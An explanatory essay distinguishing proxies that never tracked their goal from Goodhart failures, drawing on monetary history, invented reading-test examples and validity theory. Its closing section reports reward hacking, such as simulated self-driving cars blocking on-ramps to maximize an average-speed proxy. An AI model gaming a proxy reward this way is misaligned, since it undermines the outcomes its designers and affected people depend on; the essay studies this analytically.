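# Proxies that were invalid from the start, and how they differ from Goodhart failures

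## What does it mean for a proxy to be wrong from the start?

A proxy is something that people measure or reward in place of a goal they cannot easily observe. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and central banks have used the quantity of money as a proxy for future inflation. AI developers rely on proxies at most stages of their work, including the benchmark scores they publish and the human ratings they train models on. Some proxies track the goal well only until people begin to optimize for them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this pattern. By contrast, a proxy is *invalid from the start* if, in its intended use, it did not track the goal even before anyone optimized for it.

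Writers often use "Goodhart's law" for both failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have applied the law so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

### Goal, proxy and pressure

In the same paper's notation, a regulator (whoever uses the measure) wants the world to be in a state s where the goal, G(s), is high. The regulator cannot see G(s), so it acts on the proxy, M(s). In the simplest case, it accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, much as a university admits only applicants above a cut-off score. Optimization pressure is how hard someone pushes to make the proxy high, and here it grows as c rises. The university applies this pressure by selecting among applicants as they already are. A school that trains its pupils to score higher also applies it, but does so by intervening, which means changing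 the world in order to change the proxy.

Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, is the usual summary of how well a proxy tracks a goal. At 1 the two rise and fall together in a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. If the relation is linear and both are measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from their averages, people who score m on the proxy will average r × m on the goal, where r is the correlation. A correlation holds for a particular group under particular conditions, and it can change when either does.

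Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and its proxy. A proxy that had no relationship to the goal to begin with can't fail in this way.

### A regularity that was good first

Goodhart's observation came from a disappointment at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict the British demand for money, meaning how much money people held. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalled that the results suggested a "quite stable" relationship, both for narrow money and for a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this work as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending and steering the money supply through interest rates, a system that began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster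 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the estimated relationship failed within a couple of years. Goodhart blames much of this on the change of system. Banks that were now free to compete offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of Goodhart's paper from the period, describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

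Similar equations went wrong in most developed countries. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains that each country had naturally chosen as its target the monetary measure that seemed to have the most stable link to incomes, and hence to inflation. He would have expected these links to weaken somewhat after the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen. This led him to remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

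The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities.

Both sentences assume that the proxy was good at first. Goodhart's requires an observed regularity, and in the other, a measure can only "cease" to be good if it was good before. Steele (1999) makes this restriction explicit in *What is Goodhart's Law?* Steele writes that the possibility of entirely spurious statistical regularities is important but is not the point of Goodhart's law, which concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

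The historical case may be a little less clear-cut than this suggests. Choosing the measure with the best past record out of several partly selects for luck, so some of the chosen monetary measures may always have had weaker links to income than their records implied. But the British relationship did not look accidental at the time, and Goodhart can point to a specific change in banks' behaviour that would have broken it.

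### Two reading tests

This example and its numbers are invented. A school wants to know how well its 300 eleven-year-olds understand what they read. The most reliable way is for a teacher to give each pupil an unfamiliar text and discuss it with them. Each interview takes most of an hour, so the teachers interview only a sample of pupils, and the school looks for a written test to use instead.

Test A is a 40-word vocabulary quiz. On the first day, its scores correlate 0.6 with the interview ratings. This is plausible because children who read a lot meet more words, and children who know more words can follow more texts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top-scoring fifth of pupils will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the quiz. Their comprehension will then average 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, about the level of a pupil who outperforms 80% of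 the year. The school then starts publishing class averages, the word list gets out, and teachers drill it. By the summer, high scores mostly reflect attention during the drills, and the correlation has fallen to 0.1.

Test B looks much more like a reading test, with a passage followed by multiple-choice questions. But its writer has made every correct option longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones, so nearly every pupil can answer nearly every question correctly without reading the passage. The remaining differences in scores come from carelessness and luck. The correlation between scores and the interviews is about zero on the first day, when no pupil or teacher has seen the test before, and is still about zero in the summer.

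| Invented figures | Correlation with comprehension, first day | Correlation in the summer | Average comprehension of the top-scoring fifth, first day | The same, in the summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (vocabulary quiz) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.84 above the mean | 0.14 above the mean |
| Test B (passage not needed) | 0 | 0 | at the mean | at the mean |

A head teacher who first looked at the figures in the summer would see two useless tests and could not tell from the correlations that they had different histories. But the tests need different remedies. For Test A, the school can draw 40 new words every year, keep them secret, or stop publishing the averages. None of these would fix Test B, because secret or new questions with the same flaw would still fail. For that test, the school needs questions that a pupil cannot answer without the passage.

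Test A closely resembles an example from the testing specialist Daniel Koretz. In *Measuring Up* (2008), he imagines a magazine that compares internship applicants' vocabularies by testing them on 40 words. Someone intercepts the applicants on their way in and teaches them all 40. Most then score well whatever their vocabulary, and those who listened to the lesson beat those who did not. Koretz insists that "the 40 words were fine" and that this required no flaw in the test.

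The difference matters because limiting optimization can preserve a sound proxy's relationship with the goal but cannot repair an invalid proxy. Reducing optimization pressure can at best return an invalid proxy to its original state, in which it already failed to track the goal.

### Three ways of being wrong from the start

A proxy can be wrong from the start because it has no association with the goal, as with Test B, or because the association is reversed. If the school judged reading ability by the hours of extra reading help each pupil receives, the weakest readers would rank highest, because they get the most help. Once somebody notices the reversal, the proxy is informative, because the school can read the ranking upside down. Until then it does more damage than a random proxy, because selecting on it systematically picks the wrong pupils. There is little to argue about in these cases,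 since people can settle the matter by checking the correlation once they have observed the goal directly in enough instances. The disputes concern proxies that do correlate with the goal, sometimes well.

**A proxy can correlate with a goal only because a third factor affects both.** In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a shared cause X, here the child's age. Proxy and goal each equal X plus an independent error. If X has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of two-thirds, the correlation between proxy and goal is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.6, the same as for Test A. Among children of exactly the same age, the correlation is zero. So we cannot tell from the whole-school correlation whether the proxy is a vocabulary quiz or shoe size.

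Shoe size is, in a sense, a valid proxy for reading ability. Manheim and Garrabrant write that, as long as we ignore X, "the metric is valid as a proxy for the goal", and knowing the shoe sizes of two unseen pupils would help someone guess which of them reads better. But shoe size is nearly worthless for comparing classmates, and giving pupils bigger shoes would not improve their reading.

Steele's own illustration of Goodhart's law raises the same difficulty. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and Steele treats the correlation as genuine. If a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will marry and have children without rings. This fits Goodhart's law, because a real regularity collapsed when the government used it for control. Another description is that ring sales were a valid proxy for a hospital planning its maternity beds but were invalid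 from the start for a government that wanted fewer births. The second description seems to me more accurate about cause and effect, since ring sales never influenced births, but it makes validity depend on how the proxy is used as well as on the data.

Real reading tests with Test B's flaw mostly belong here too. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, college undergraduates answered SAT reading questions without the passages. They scored well above chance, and those who did better also tended to have higher verbal SAT scores. In *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*, Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013) found that scores without the passages on this test for adolescents and adults rose with IQ, verbal comprehension and broad reading skills. Such a test can therefore rank people much as a good reading test would, because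 people with wide knowledge and large vocabularies usually read well. Ready and colleagues think the results call the Nelson–Denny test's validity into question. Lee, Godwin and Drieghe are less concerned. They cite accuracy of 44% to 47% without the passages, against 20% by guessing, and conclude that the test clearly measures more than general knowledge.

A proxy can be wrong from the start because it captures a small part of the goal. Koretz gives two reasons why achievement tests are always incomplete. Some goals of education, such as the motivation to learn or the ability to work in groups, are poorly suited to large-scale testing. Even where testing works well, a test is a small sample from a very large domain.

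A partial measure can still look excellent. Suppose that comprehension consists of four equally important skills, and that a test measures one of them perfectly and ignores the rest. If the skills are independent, the test correlates 0.5 with comprehension. If each pair of skills correlates 0.5, as may well be the case when the same children are good at everything, the test's correlation with comprehension rises to about 0.79. That is higher than Test A's, even though this test leaves out three-quarters of the goal. The correlation will stay that high only while the skills remain correlated with each other, and a school that teaches the tested skill at the expense of the others will make them less so.

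People disagree about whether such a test was wrong from the start or went wrong later. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that leaving out most of a domain, as a political poll leaves out most voters, is not a big problem when little depends on the scores. When the stakes are high, teachers have a strong incentive to concentrate on the sampled content, and scores inflate. On this account, a partial test is sound until the stakes rise. This is convincing if the test is a fair sample of the domain, such as 40 well-chosen words. It is less convincing if the test omits a whole skill and its users report the result as "reading comprehension", because the test never gave them direct evidence about the omitted skill. Koretz would say the error is in their claim, because validity is a property of the inference, not of the test by itself. A good end-of-course statistics exam, for example, supports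 conclusions about basic statistics but only very weak ones about mathematics in general.

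## What makes a measure valid?

Psychologists have argued about what makes a measure valid for about a century, because they cannot directly observe much of what they want to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such an attribute a *construct*. Reading comprehension is also a construct. The teachers' interviews in the school example come closer to it than a written test does, but teachers cannot observe it directly either. Under the main theories of validity, Test B, which pupils can answer without reading the passage, is a bad test of comprehension. The theories differ on why, and on whether Test A, the vocabulary quiz, is valid even on the first day.

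### Whatever it correlates with

Many early testing specialists equated validity with correlation. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Bingham, who in 1937 defined validity as the correlation of test scores with "some other objective measure" of the same thing, and Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". The measure that test scores are compared with is the *criterion*, a more direct or more trusted observation of the goal.

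By this standard, Test A is a fairly valid measure of comprehension on the first day and a very poor one by the summer, while Test B is invalid throughout. These verdicts are sensible and easy to calculate. But shoe size correlates 0.6 with reading ability across a primary school, which makes it as valid a measure as Test A. The psychologist Denny Borsboom adds, in the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that nearly everything in the social sciences correlates at least slightly with everything else. On the early view, nearly any measure is therefore valid to some degree for nearly anything.

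That view also assumes that the criterion is valid. If the teachers' interviews mostly reward confident talkers, a high correlation with them doesn't show that a measure is valid. The school could check the interviews against a better criterion, but it would then have to check that criterion as well.

### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) offered a way to validate a test when no criterion is good enough to judge it by. A theory of a construct links it by laws to other constructs and, eventually, to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of laws a *nomological network*. If a test measures the construct, its scores should behave as the network predicts, which the tester can check.

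Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the further results they imagine, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients diagnosed with anxiety score higher than other groups. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which counts against the ambition hypothesis. Together, these results fit anxiety better than ambition, though none of them is the criterion for anxiety.

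A network can even lead people to overrule the criterion they started with. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. They now trust the thermometer over their sense of touch because its readings fit far better with melting points, gas pressures and the theory of heat. When a prediction fails, though, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have had a flaw, and the network does not show which.

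Test B would fail quickly, because any reasonable theory of comprehension predicts that pupils will do much worse when they cannot see the passage, and on Test B they do not. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. A teacher who did this would soon have seen pupils comparing the lengths of the options.

Test A does better, and Cronbach and Meehl suggest a way to estimate how much better. In their illustration, a creativity test correlates 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task and 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which is unrelated to creativity as they define it. Squaring 0.60 shows that at least 36% of the variation in scores comes from creativity. Squaring 0.40 shows that at least 16% comes from something else, so the true share seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Test A's correlation of 0.6 with the interviews gives the same minimum of 36%.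 This minimum is tentative, because a test and the measure it is checked against may share an irrelevant influence, such as a pupil's confidence.

But Cronbach and Meehl also treat the effects of coaching as evidence about validity. They see no problem if coaching improves both test scores and schoolwork, but if it improves only the scores, they say the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. Drilling the word list improved only the scores on Test A. On this reading, the summer's collapse exposed a weakness that Test A had from the start, which is hard to reconcile with Koretz's insistence that the 40 words were fine.

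But Cronbach and Meehl, like Koretz, attach validity to inferences, and stating the inference in full mostly resolves the conflict. On the first day, the school could soundly infer that undrilled pupils with high scores tend to understand more of what they read. It could never soundly make the broader inference that any pupil with a high score, drilled or not, probably understands more.

This approach requires a lot of work from testers. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

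### Separating the trait from the method

A test score depends on the method of testing as well as the trait being tested. Some pupils do well on multiple choice whatever the subject, and some raters give people they like high marks for everything. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed separating the two influences by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing the correlations. Suppose the school measures comprehension and arithmetic, each with a written quiz and an interview.

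| Invented correlations | Comprehension, quiz (Test A) | Arithmetic, quiz | Comprehension, interview | Arithmetic, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, quiz (Test A) | (0.85) | | | |
| Arithmetic, quiz | 0.40 | (0.88) | | |
| Comprehension, interview | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Arithmetic, interview | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.45 | (0.82) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a measure agrees with itself when pupils take it twice. The school then works through the other figures:

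1. It finds the pairs that share a trait but not a method. These correlations, 0.60 for comprehension and 0.65 for arithmetic, should be well above zero. Campbell and Fiske call this *convergent* validity.
2. It compares them with the pairs that share neither trait nor method, which correlate 0.30. The same-trait correlations should be higher.
3. It compares them with the pairs that share only a method, which correlate 0.40 (the two quizzes) and 0.45 (the two interviews). The same-trait correlations should be higher than these too.

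The second and third steps check *discriminant* validity, meaning that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of something else. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to correlate in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses. Test A passes. The gap between 0.40 and 0.30 roughly shows how much the quiz format adds to the correlation between the two subjects.

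Now suppose Test B replaces Test A, and the same writer sets an arithmetic quiz in which the correct options are again the longest. The two quizzes might correlate 0.55, because careless pupils lose marks on both. Test B correlates zero with the comprehension interviews, and the new arithmetic quiz correlates perhaps 0.05 with the arithmetic interviews. Someone who saw only the 0.55 could take it as a sign of general academic ability. But across the whole matrix, measures that share a method correlate far more strongly than measures that share a trait, so the school is mostly learning how pupils handle a certain kind of test paper.

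Campbell and Fiske found this pattern repeatedly in published data. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on traits such as courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. School drive was the only trait whose two measures correlated more highly with each other than with the other method's measures of different traits, and that correlation was just 0.16. A later study used interviews to measure people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses. The two attitudes correlated 0.64, which looked like good evidence of a general attitude to authority, but that evidence disappeared when the researchers added a second method, a checklist of descriptive traits.

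Shoe size will also fail the second step of the matrix if arithmetic depends on age in the same way as reading does, because it will then correlate 0.6 with both across the whole school. But a tester can never fully establish discriminant validity, because they can only rule out the traits that somebody thought to include. Psychologists still use the matrix, and Marsh et al. have extended it with latent correlations, which allow for random error in the measures. Someone testing AI models can build the same kind of matrix, with abilities as the traits and question formats as the methods.

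If two methods of measuring a trait give different results, one or both may be bad. Campbell and Fiske also raise the possibility that the trait is "not a functional unity", in which case the results differ because there is no single thing to measure.

### What a score means

The traditional account treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate types, any one of which could substitute for the others. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) rejects this and defends the unified view from his 1989 handbook chapter. He defines validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the way people interpret scores and act on them. In his view, validity can change with the people and the setting because it is a property of what the scores mean, which can also change.

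Messick distinguishes six aspects of this judgment. The *content* aspect concerns whether the tasks are relevant and cover the whole domain. The *substantive* aspect concerns whether people use the mental processes the tester intends. The *structural* aspect concerns whether the scoring suits the construct. A single total, for example, lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, which suits only some constructs. The *generalizability* aspect concerns whether scores mean the same across groups, settings and tasks. The *external* aspect covers correlations with other measures, including those in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. The *consequential* aspect covers the effects of using the test and is the most disputed.

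An expert who looked only at content would prefer Test B to Test A, because Test B has passages and questions about them. But Test B fails on the substantive aspect, because the pupils compare the lengths of the options instead of reading.

Messick also names two main threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test misses important parts of the construct, and *construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something other than the construct affects scores. Such outside factors can make a test too hard for some people, as when poor readers struggle with the wording of an exam in another subject, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

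Test A underrepresents comprehension from the first day, because its questions cover single words and never a text. Once teachers drill the list, the test also becomes easy for reasons unrelated to comprehension. Test B captures none of the construct, and the only consistent differences in its scores come from carelessness. In Messick's view, then, Test B is invalid however its scores are interpreted, while the validity of Test A depends on what the school writes in its reports. "Knows a lot of words, so probably reads well" is a fair interpretation of a high first-day score, but "Can follow an argument" is not.

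The two threats are easier to define than to identify. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards included it in a broader construct called mathematical power. A user can often redefine the construct so that a flaw no longer counts as one, and only an argument about the construct can show whether the new definition is reasonable.

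### Causes instead of correlations

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. In his earlier dissertation, Borsboom separates validity from *validation*, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. On this account, Messick's six aspects describe ways of investigating validity rather than define it.

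Borsboom's examples show how much this differs from correlation. During a storm, the loudness of thunder rises and falls almost perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, because both depend on the discharge's strength and distance. But recording the thunder does not measure the lightning. Height and weight correlate about 0.80 in the general population, but bathroom scales do not measure height. A perfect measurement can also lack any correlation with what it measures. If a set of rods all have the same length, a metre stick's readings cannot correlate with their true lengths, because neither varies, yet the stick measures every rod correctly.

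Shoe size fails this criterion because reading well does not make a child's feet grow. Test B fails because differences in comprehension do not affect its scores. Test A is harder to judge. Children who understand more of what they read may work out the meanings of more new words and so build larger vocabularies. If so, comprehension causes some of the variation in scores, and Test A meets the criterion. If vocabulary affects comprehension but not the reverse, Test A is a valid measure of vocabulary but only a predictor of comprehension. The correlation of 0.6 is compatible with both explanations, so the school would have to find out how children learn words to decide between them.

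The requirement that the attribute exist can rule out a measure before anyone collects data. If "attitude to authority" is only a label for several unrelated attitudes, no questionnaire can validly measure it. Stone (2019), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, makes a related distinction between the validity of a measure and the legitimacy of the construct. Rewriting the questions can improve a bad measure only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists.

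The most serious objection to the causal account is that many useful scores would fail on this ground. Suppose that comprehension is four separate skills. A school could still average them and use the result to decide who needs help, and it seems perverse to call a helpful average invalid. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), which develops the causal account further, replies in effect that the school should not confuse prediction with measurement. The average may predict very well which pupils will struggle, and the school can defend it on those grounds without claiming to have measured a single attribute. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, also wants to separate support for what a score means from support for using it, and blames the word "validity" for conflating the two.

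This reply is persuasive, but it means that a user who cares only about prediction can have a good proxy that is not a valid measure, and needs another word for what makes it good. Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, suggests that on the causal definition "validity" adds nothing to "measurement". Another weakness of the original account is that any causal influence is enough, however faint. A reading test would be valid even if comprehension produced only 1% of the differences in its scores. Higgins and colleagues fix this by requiring a causal relationship of "sufficient strength", but this brings back the question of degree, which Borsboom had hoped to keep out of the concept.

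### Evidence or truth

Kane's argument-based approach, the main current rival to the causal account, starts from how someone wants to use the scores. The user sets out the chain of inferences from a person's answers to a decision, then asks whether it is complete, coherent and plausible. For Test A, the chain might be that this pupil knew most of the 40 words, so she has a large vocabulary, so she probably understands what she reads, so she does not need extra help. Drilling breaks the step from the 40 words to the whole vocabulary, but not the step from vocabulary to comprehension. Test B's chain fails at the first step, because a correct answer is no sign that the pupil understood the passage.

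An argument can also look complete because nobody noticed that a step was missing. In 1992 Kane worked through seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick points out that none of them covered the structural aspect, which here means whether a single total was the right way to score the test.

Borsboom and Markus (2013), in *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, raise a deeper objection to Kane's theory. If validity depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation, a false interpretation can be highly valid. In the 18th century, chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and tried to measure it. No such substance exists, but at face value Kane's theory seems to imply that their interpretations were valid at the time, because the available evidence supported them.

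Kane's defenders can answer that people only ever have evidence to go on, and that any judgment of validity is open to revision. This is reasonable advice for a school that has to choose a test, but it works less well as a description of what went wrong. On a strict reading of the evidence-based view, the phlogiston measurements were valid until the evidence changed, which makes a mistake that was there from the start look like a decline. On the causal account, they were never valid. Whether a proxy tracked its goal from the start is likewise a question of fact, and its users may have had excellent reasons for wrongly believing that it did.

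The causal account also applies to Goodhart failures, in which a valid measure stops being valid. Higgins and colleagues distinguish the *validity potential* of a procedure in the abstract from the *realised validity* of particular scores. As a measure of vocabulary, Test A has the same validity potential in the summer as on the first day, and it would work well again in a school where nobody had seen the list. Its summer scores have little realised validity because they mostly reflect the drilling. Test B has no validity potential as a measure of comprehension in any school.

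## Does the four-way Goodhart classification assume the proxy was sound at first?

Scott Garrabrant proposed the standard classification of Goodhart failures in a December 2017 blog post. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits David Manheim with helping to write it up as the paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Its four types (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) all concern proxies that had some relationship to the goal before anyone optimized for them. Manheim and Garrabrant make this fairly clear in their opening lines, which describe the failure as what happens when someone pushes "a metric which can be used to improve a system" too far. Test B, the reading test that pupils can pass without reading the passage, was never such a metric.

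This doesn't settle the question. The paper also discusses several cases that are hard to classify, and people often use the four types more broadly than its definition of a Goodhart effect as a "collapse of the statistical relationship" allows.

### What each type takes for granted

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for high values of an imperfect proxy also selects for high values of its error. The model is M = G + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve. A pupil with an outstanding score is probably a good reader who was also lucky on the day, so her comprehension is probably less outstanding than her score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental type, because nobody who uses an inexact proxy can avoid it.

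The equation includes the prior relationship, since M is the sum of G and noise. If G has a variance of 1 and the noise is independent of it with variance σ², the correlation between proxy and goal is 1 ÷ √(1 + σ²). A noise variance of 16/9 gives a correlation of 0.6, the same as for Test A, and a noise variance of 99 gives 0.1. The correlation stays above zero for any finite noise variance.

"Collapse" is also a slightly odd word for this. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional type isn't really Goodhart's law, because the proxy was decent but imperfect from the start and gets no worse at the upper end. The figures for Test A mostly support this. The correlation between quiz scores and comprehension is only about 0.33 among the top-scoring fifth of pupils, but that is because their quiz scores vary less. An extra standard deviation on the quiz still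 goes with an extra 0.6 of a standard deviation in comprehension, as in the rest of the year.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people learned how the proxy relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give two versions:

- In *model insufficiency*, someone has fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases. The proxy equals the goal plus an error that is small in those cases and large elsewhere, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve.
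- In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself is different beyond some threshold a. The goal equals M + x when M is at most a, and M + y when M is above it. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for.

The definition of this type refers to "ordinary worlds in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal was observed". A gauge that had always given random readings would have no ordinary range in which it was accurate.

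Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. The regulator sees that the proxy and the goal are correlated, acts to raise the proxy, and breaks the correlation by doing so. A teacher who alters grades directly makes them useless as a sign of learning. A teacher can also intervene on a step between the goal and the proxy. Suppose comprehension makes pupils confident and confidence raises their scores. If the teacher makes every pupil equally confident by other means, scores will rise and will no longer depend on comprehension. The intervention may also affect a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. In the paper's example, two tests correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests, and a teacher who trains general test-taking skills is likely to weaken the correlation.

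Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal Goodhart does not require any misunderstanding. A model of wind speeds may be correct until someone relies on it to build so many windmills that they slow the wind. People intervene because of the relationship that existed beforehand, so this type also needs a proxy that tracked the goal at first.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Sometimes the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive, as in the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras after the British offered a reward for dead ones. Sometimes the agent knows what the regulator will select for and acts first. In either case, one of the other three mechanisms causes the damage. Manheim, replying to *Some Comments*, wrote that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned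 goals or poor coordination. If that is right, the adversarial type depends on the same assumptions as the other three.

### Cases that are hard to place

Manheim and Garrabrant discuss some mistakes that a regulator can make before optimizing anything. In an *ignored additional cause*, the proxy M depends on the goal G and also on a factor X that the regulator has overlooked (M = G + X + noise). In the reverse case, the goal depends on the proxy and also on a factor that the proxy misses (G = M + X + noise). These two cases closely resemble Messick's two threats to validity, construct-irrelevant variance and construct underrepresentation.

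Suppose that markers of a written reading test unknowingly give higher marks for neat handwriting. Comprehension and ordinary marking error each have a variance of 1, the handwriting effect has a variance of 8, and all three are independent. A school that knew only about the marking error would expect scores to correlate 0.71 with comprehension, but the true figure is 0.32, even on the first day, before anyone has been selected or trained.

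Manheim and Garrabrant do not give this kind of error its own type. They describe the result as worsened regressional Goodhart if X is distributed like the error the regulator expected, and as a form of extremal Goodhart if it is distributed differently. This is reasonable for predicting what will happen when the school selects the top scorers. It is less helpful for finding out what went wrong, since selecting pupils may reveal the handwriting effect but does not cause it.

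In the *ignored shared cause* case, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both depend on age. Selecting children of a single age removes the correlation, which Manheim and Garrabrant say resembles extremal Goodhart "since the regime changed". That fits a head teacher who uses shoe size to rank the whole school by reading ability and then does the same within one class. But for a class teacher who only ever wanted to rank classmates, the regime never changed, and shoe size was invalid from the start.

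The same arithmetic applies in a third case, causal Goodhart. If a regulator intervenes to set the shared cause to one value for everybody, only the two error terms still vary, and the correlation again falls to zero. The same equations can therefore describe a causal failure, an extremal failure or a proxy that never worked, depending on what the regulator did and which comparison it cared about.

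The paper contains one model in which a proxy has no correlation with its user's goal at the start. The model illustrates Campbell's law, Donald Campbell's observation that people corrupt the indicators used to judge them. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an irrelevant factor. An agent who knows this selects on its own metric, M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's goal.

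In an invented example, a school awards places in an advanced class to the pupils with the highest test scores, which depend on comprehension (G_R) and exam technique (X). A tutoring firm decides which pupils to enter for the test, and wants the places to go to the children of its best customers. G_A is how good a customer a pupil's family is. Both G_A and X are measured from the average, so below-average values are negative. The firm enters pupils for whom G_A × X is high. This includes pupils with good technique whose families are good customers, but also pupils with poor technique whose families are poor customers, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. This choice alone does not favour good customers. But when the school picks the highest scorers, it tends to pick pupils with good technique, and in this pool their families are mostly good customers.

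The correlation between G_A and M_A is zero across all pupils, provided X averages zero, but positive among the pupils the school's rule selects. If all the factors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, and the rule selects the top fifth of pupils, the correlation among the selected pupils is about 0.79.

This reverses the usual pattern, because selection creates a relationship where there was none. But the firm's metric is not a good example of a proxy that is invalid from the start, because the firm meant to use it only together with the school's selection, and it works well for that purpose. The zero correlation in the whole population showed only that the metric was useless for pupils in general, and the firm never meant to use it on them.

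None of the four types describes Test B well. Nobody intervened, no agent gamed it, and there was no ordinary range in which it worked. The regressional type comes closest, because Test B is what remains of M = G + noise when the noise overwhelms G. But I think calling an uninformative proxy an extreme case of regressional Goodhart stretches the category too far, because the practical advice changes. When M = G + noise, the pupil with the highest score is always the best choice, however noisy the test. On Test B, the highest scorer is no better a choice than anyone else. The regressional model also can't produce a reversed ranking, such as the one by hours of extra reading help, however much noise is added.

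### Definitions of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning researchers have had to decide whether their definitions of reward hacking should require that the proxy was sound at first. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trying to earn a numerical reward. Designers usually can't write down a reward that captures exactly what they want, so they train the system on a proxy reward. *Reward hacking* is when the system does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, R, which corresponds to the goal G.

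Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require the proxy to have been good at first. They point out that a system trained on −R, the exact opposite of the true reward, would also do badly on the true reward. But they say that this is arguably not reward hacking, since −R "was not a good 'proxy' in the first place". To exclude such cases, their definition refers to a *base policy*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the base policy is some existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. The definition has two parts:

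1. A reward counts as a proxy only if, across the situations and actions that come up under the base policy, its correlation r with the true reward is above zero.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran one of their tests in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, the two are correlated. When the researchers trained the cars on average speed alone, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. In the other four environments, too, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base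 policy, and training on the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward.

The requirement that r be positive is also essential to the method they propose for preventing reward hacking, which is to penalize a policy for straying too far from the base policy. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where both gains are in standard deviations and χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. A designer who can make the right-hand side positive has guaranteed an improvement. If r is zero, the formula divides by zero and guarantees nothing about the true reward. If r is negative, the inequality turns round, and a large enough gain on the proxy guarantees a loss.

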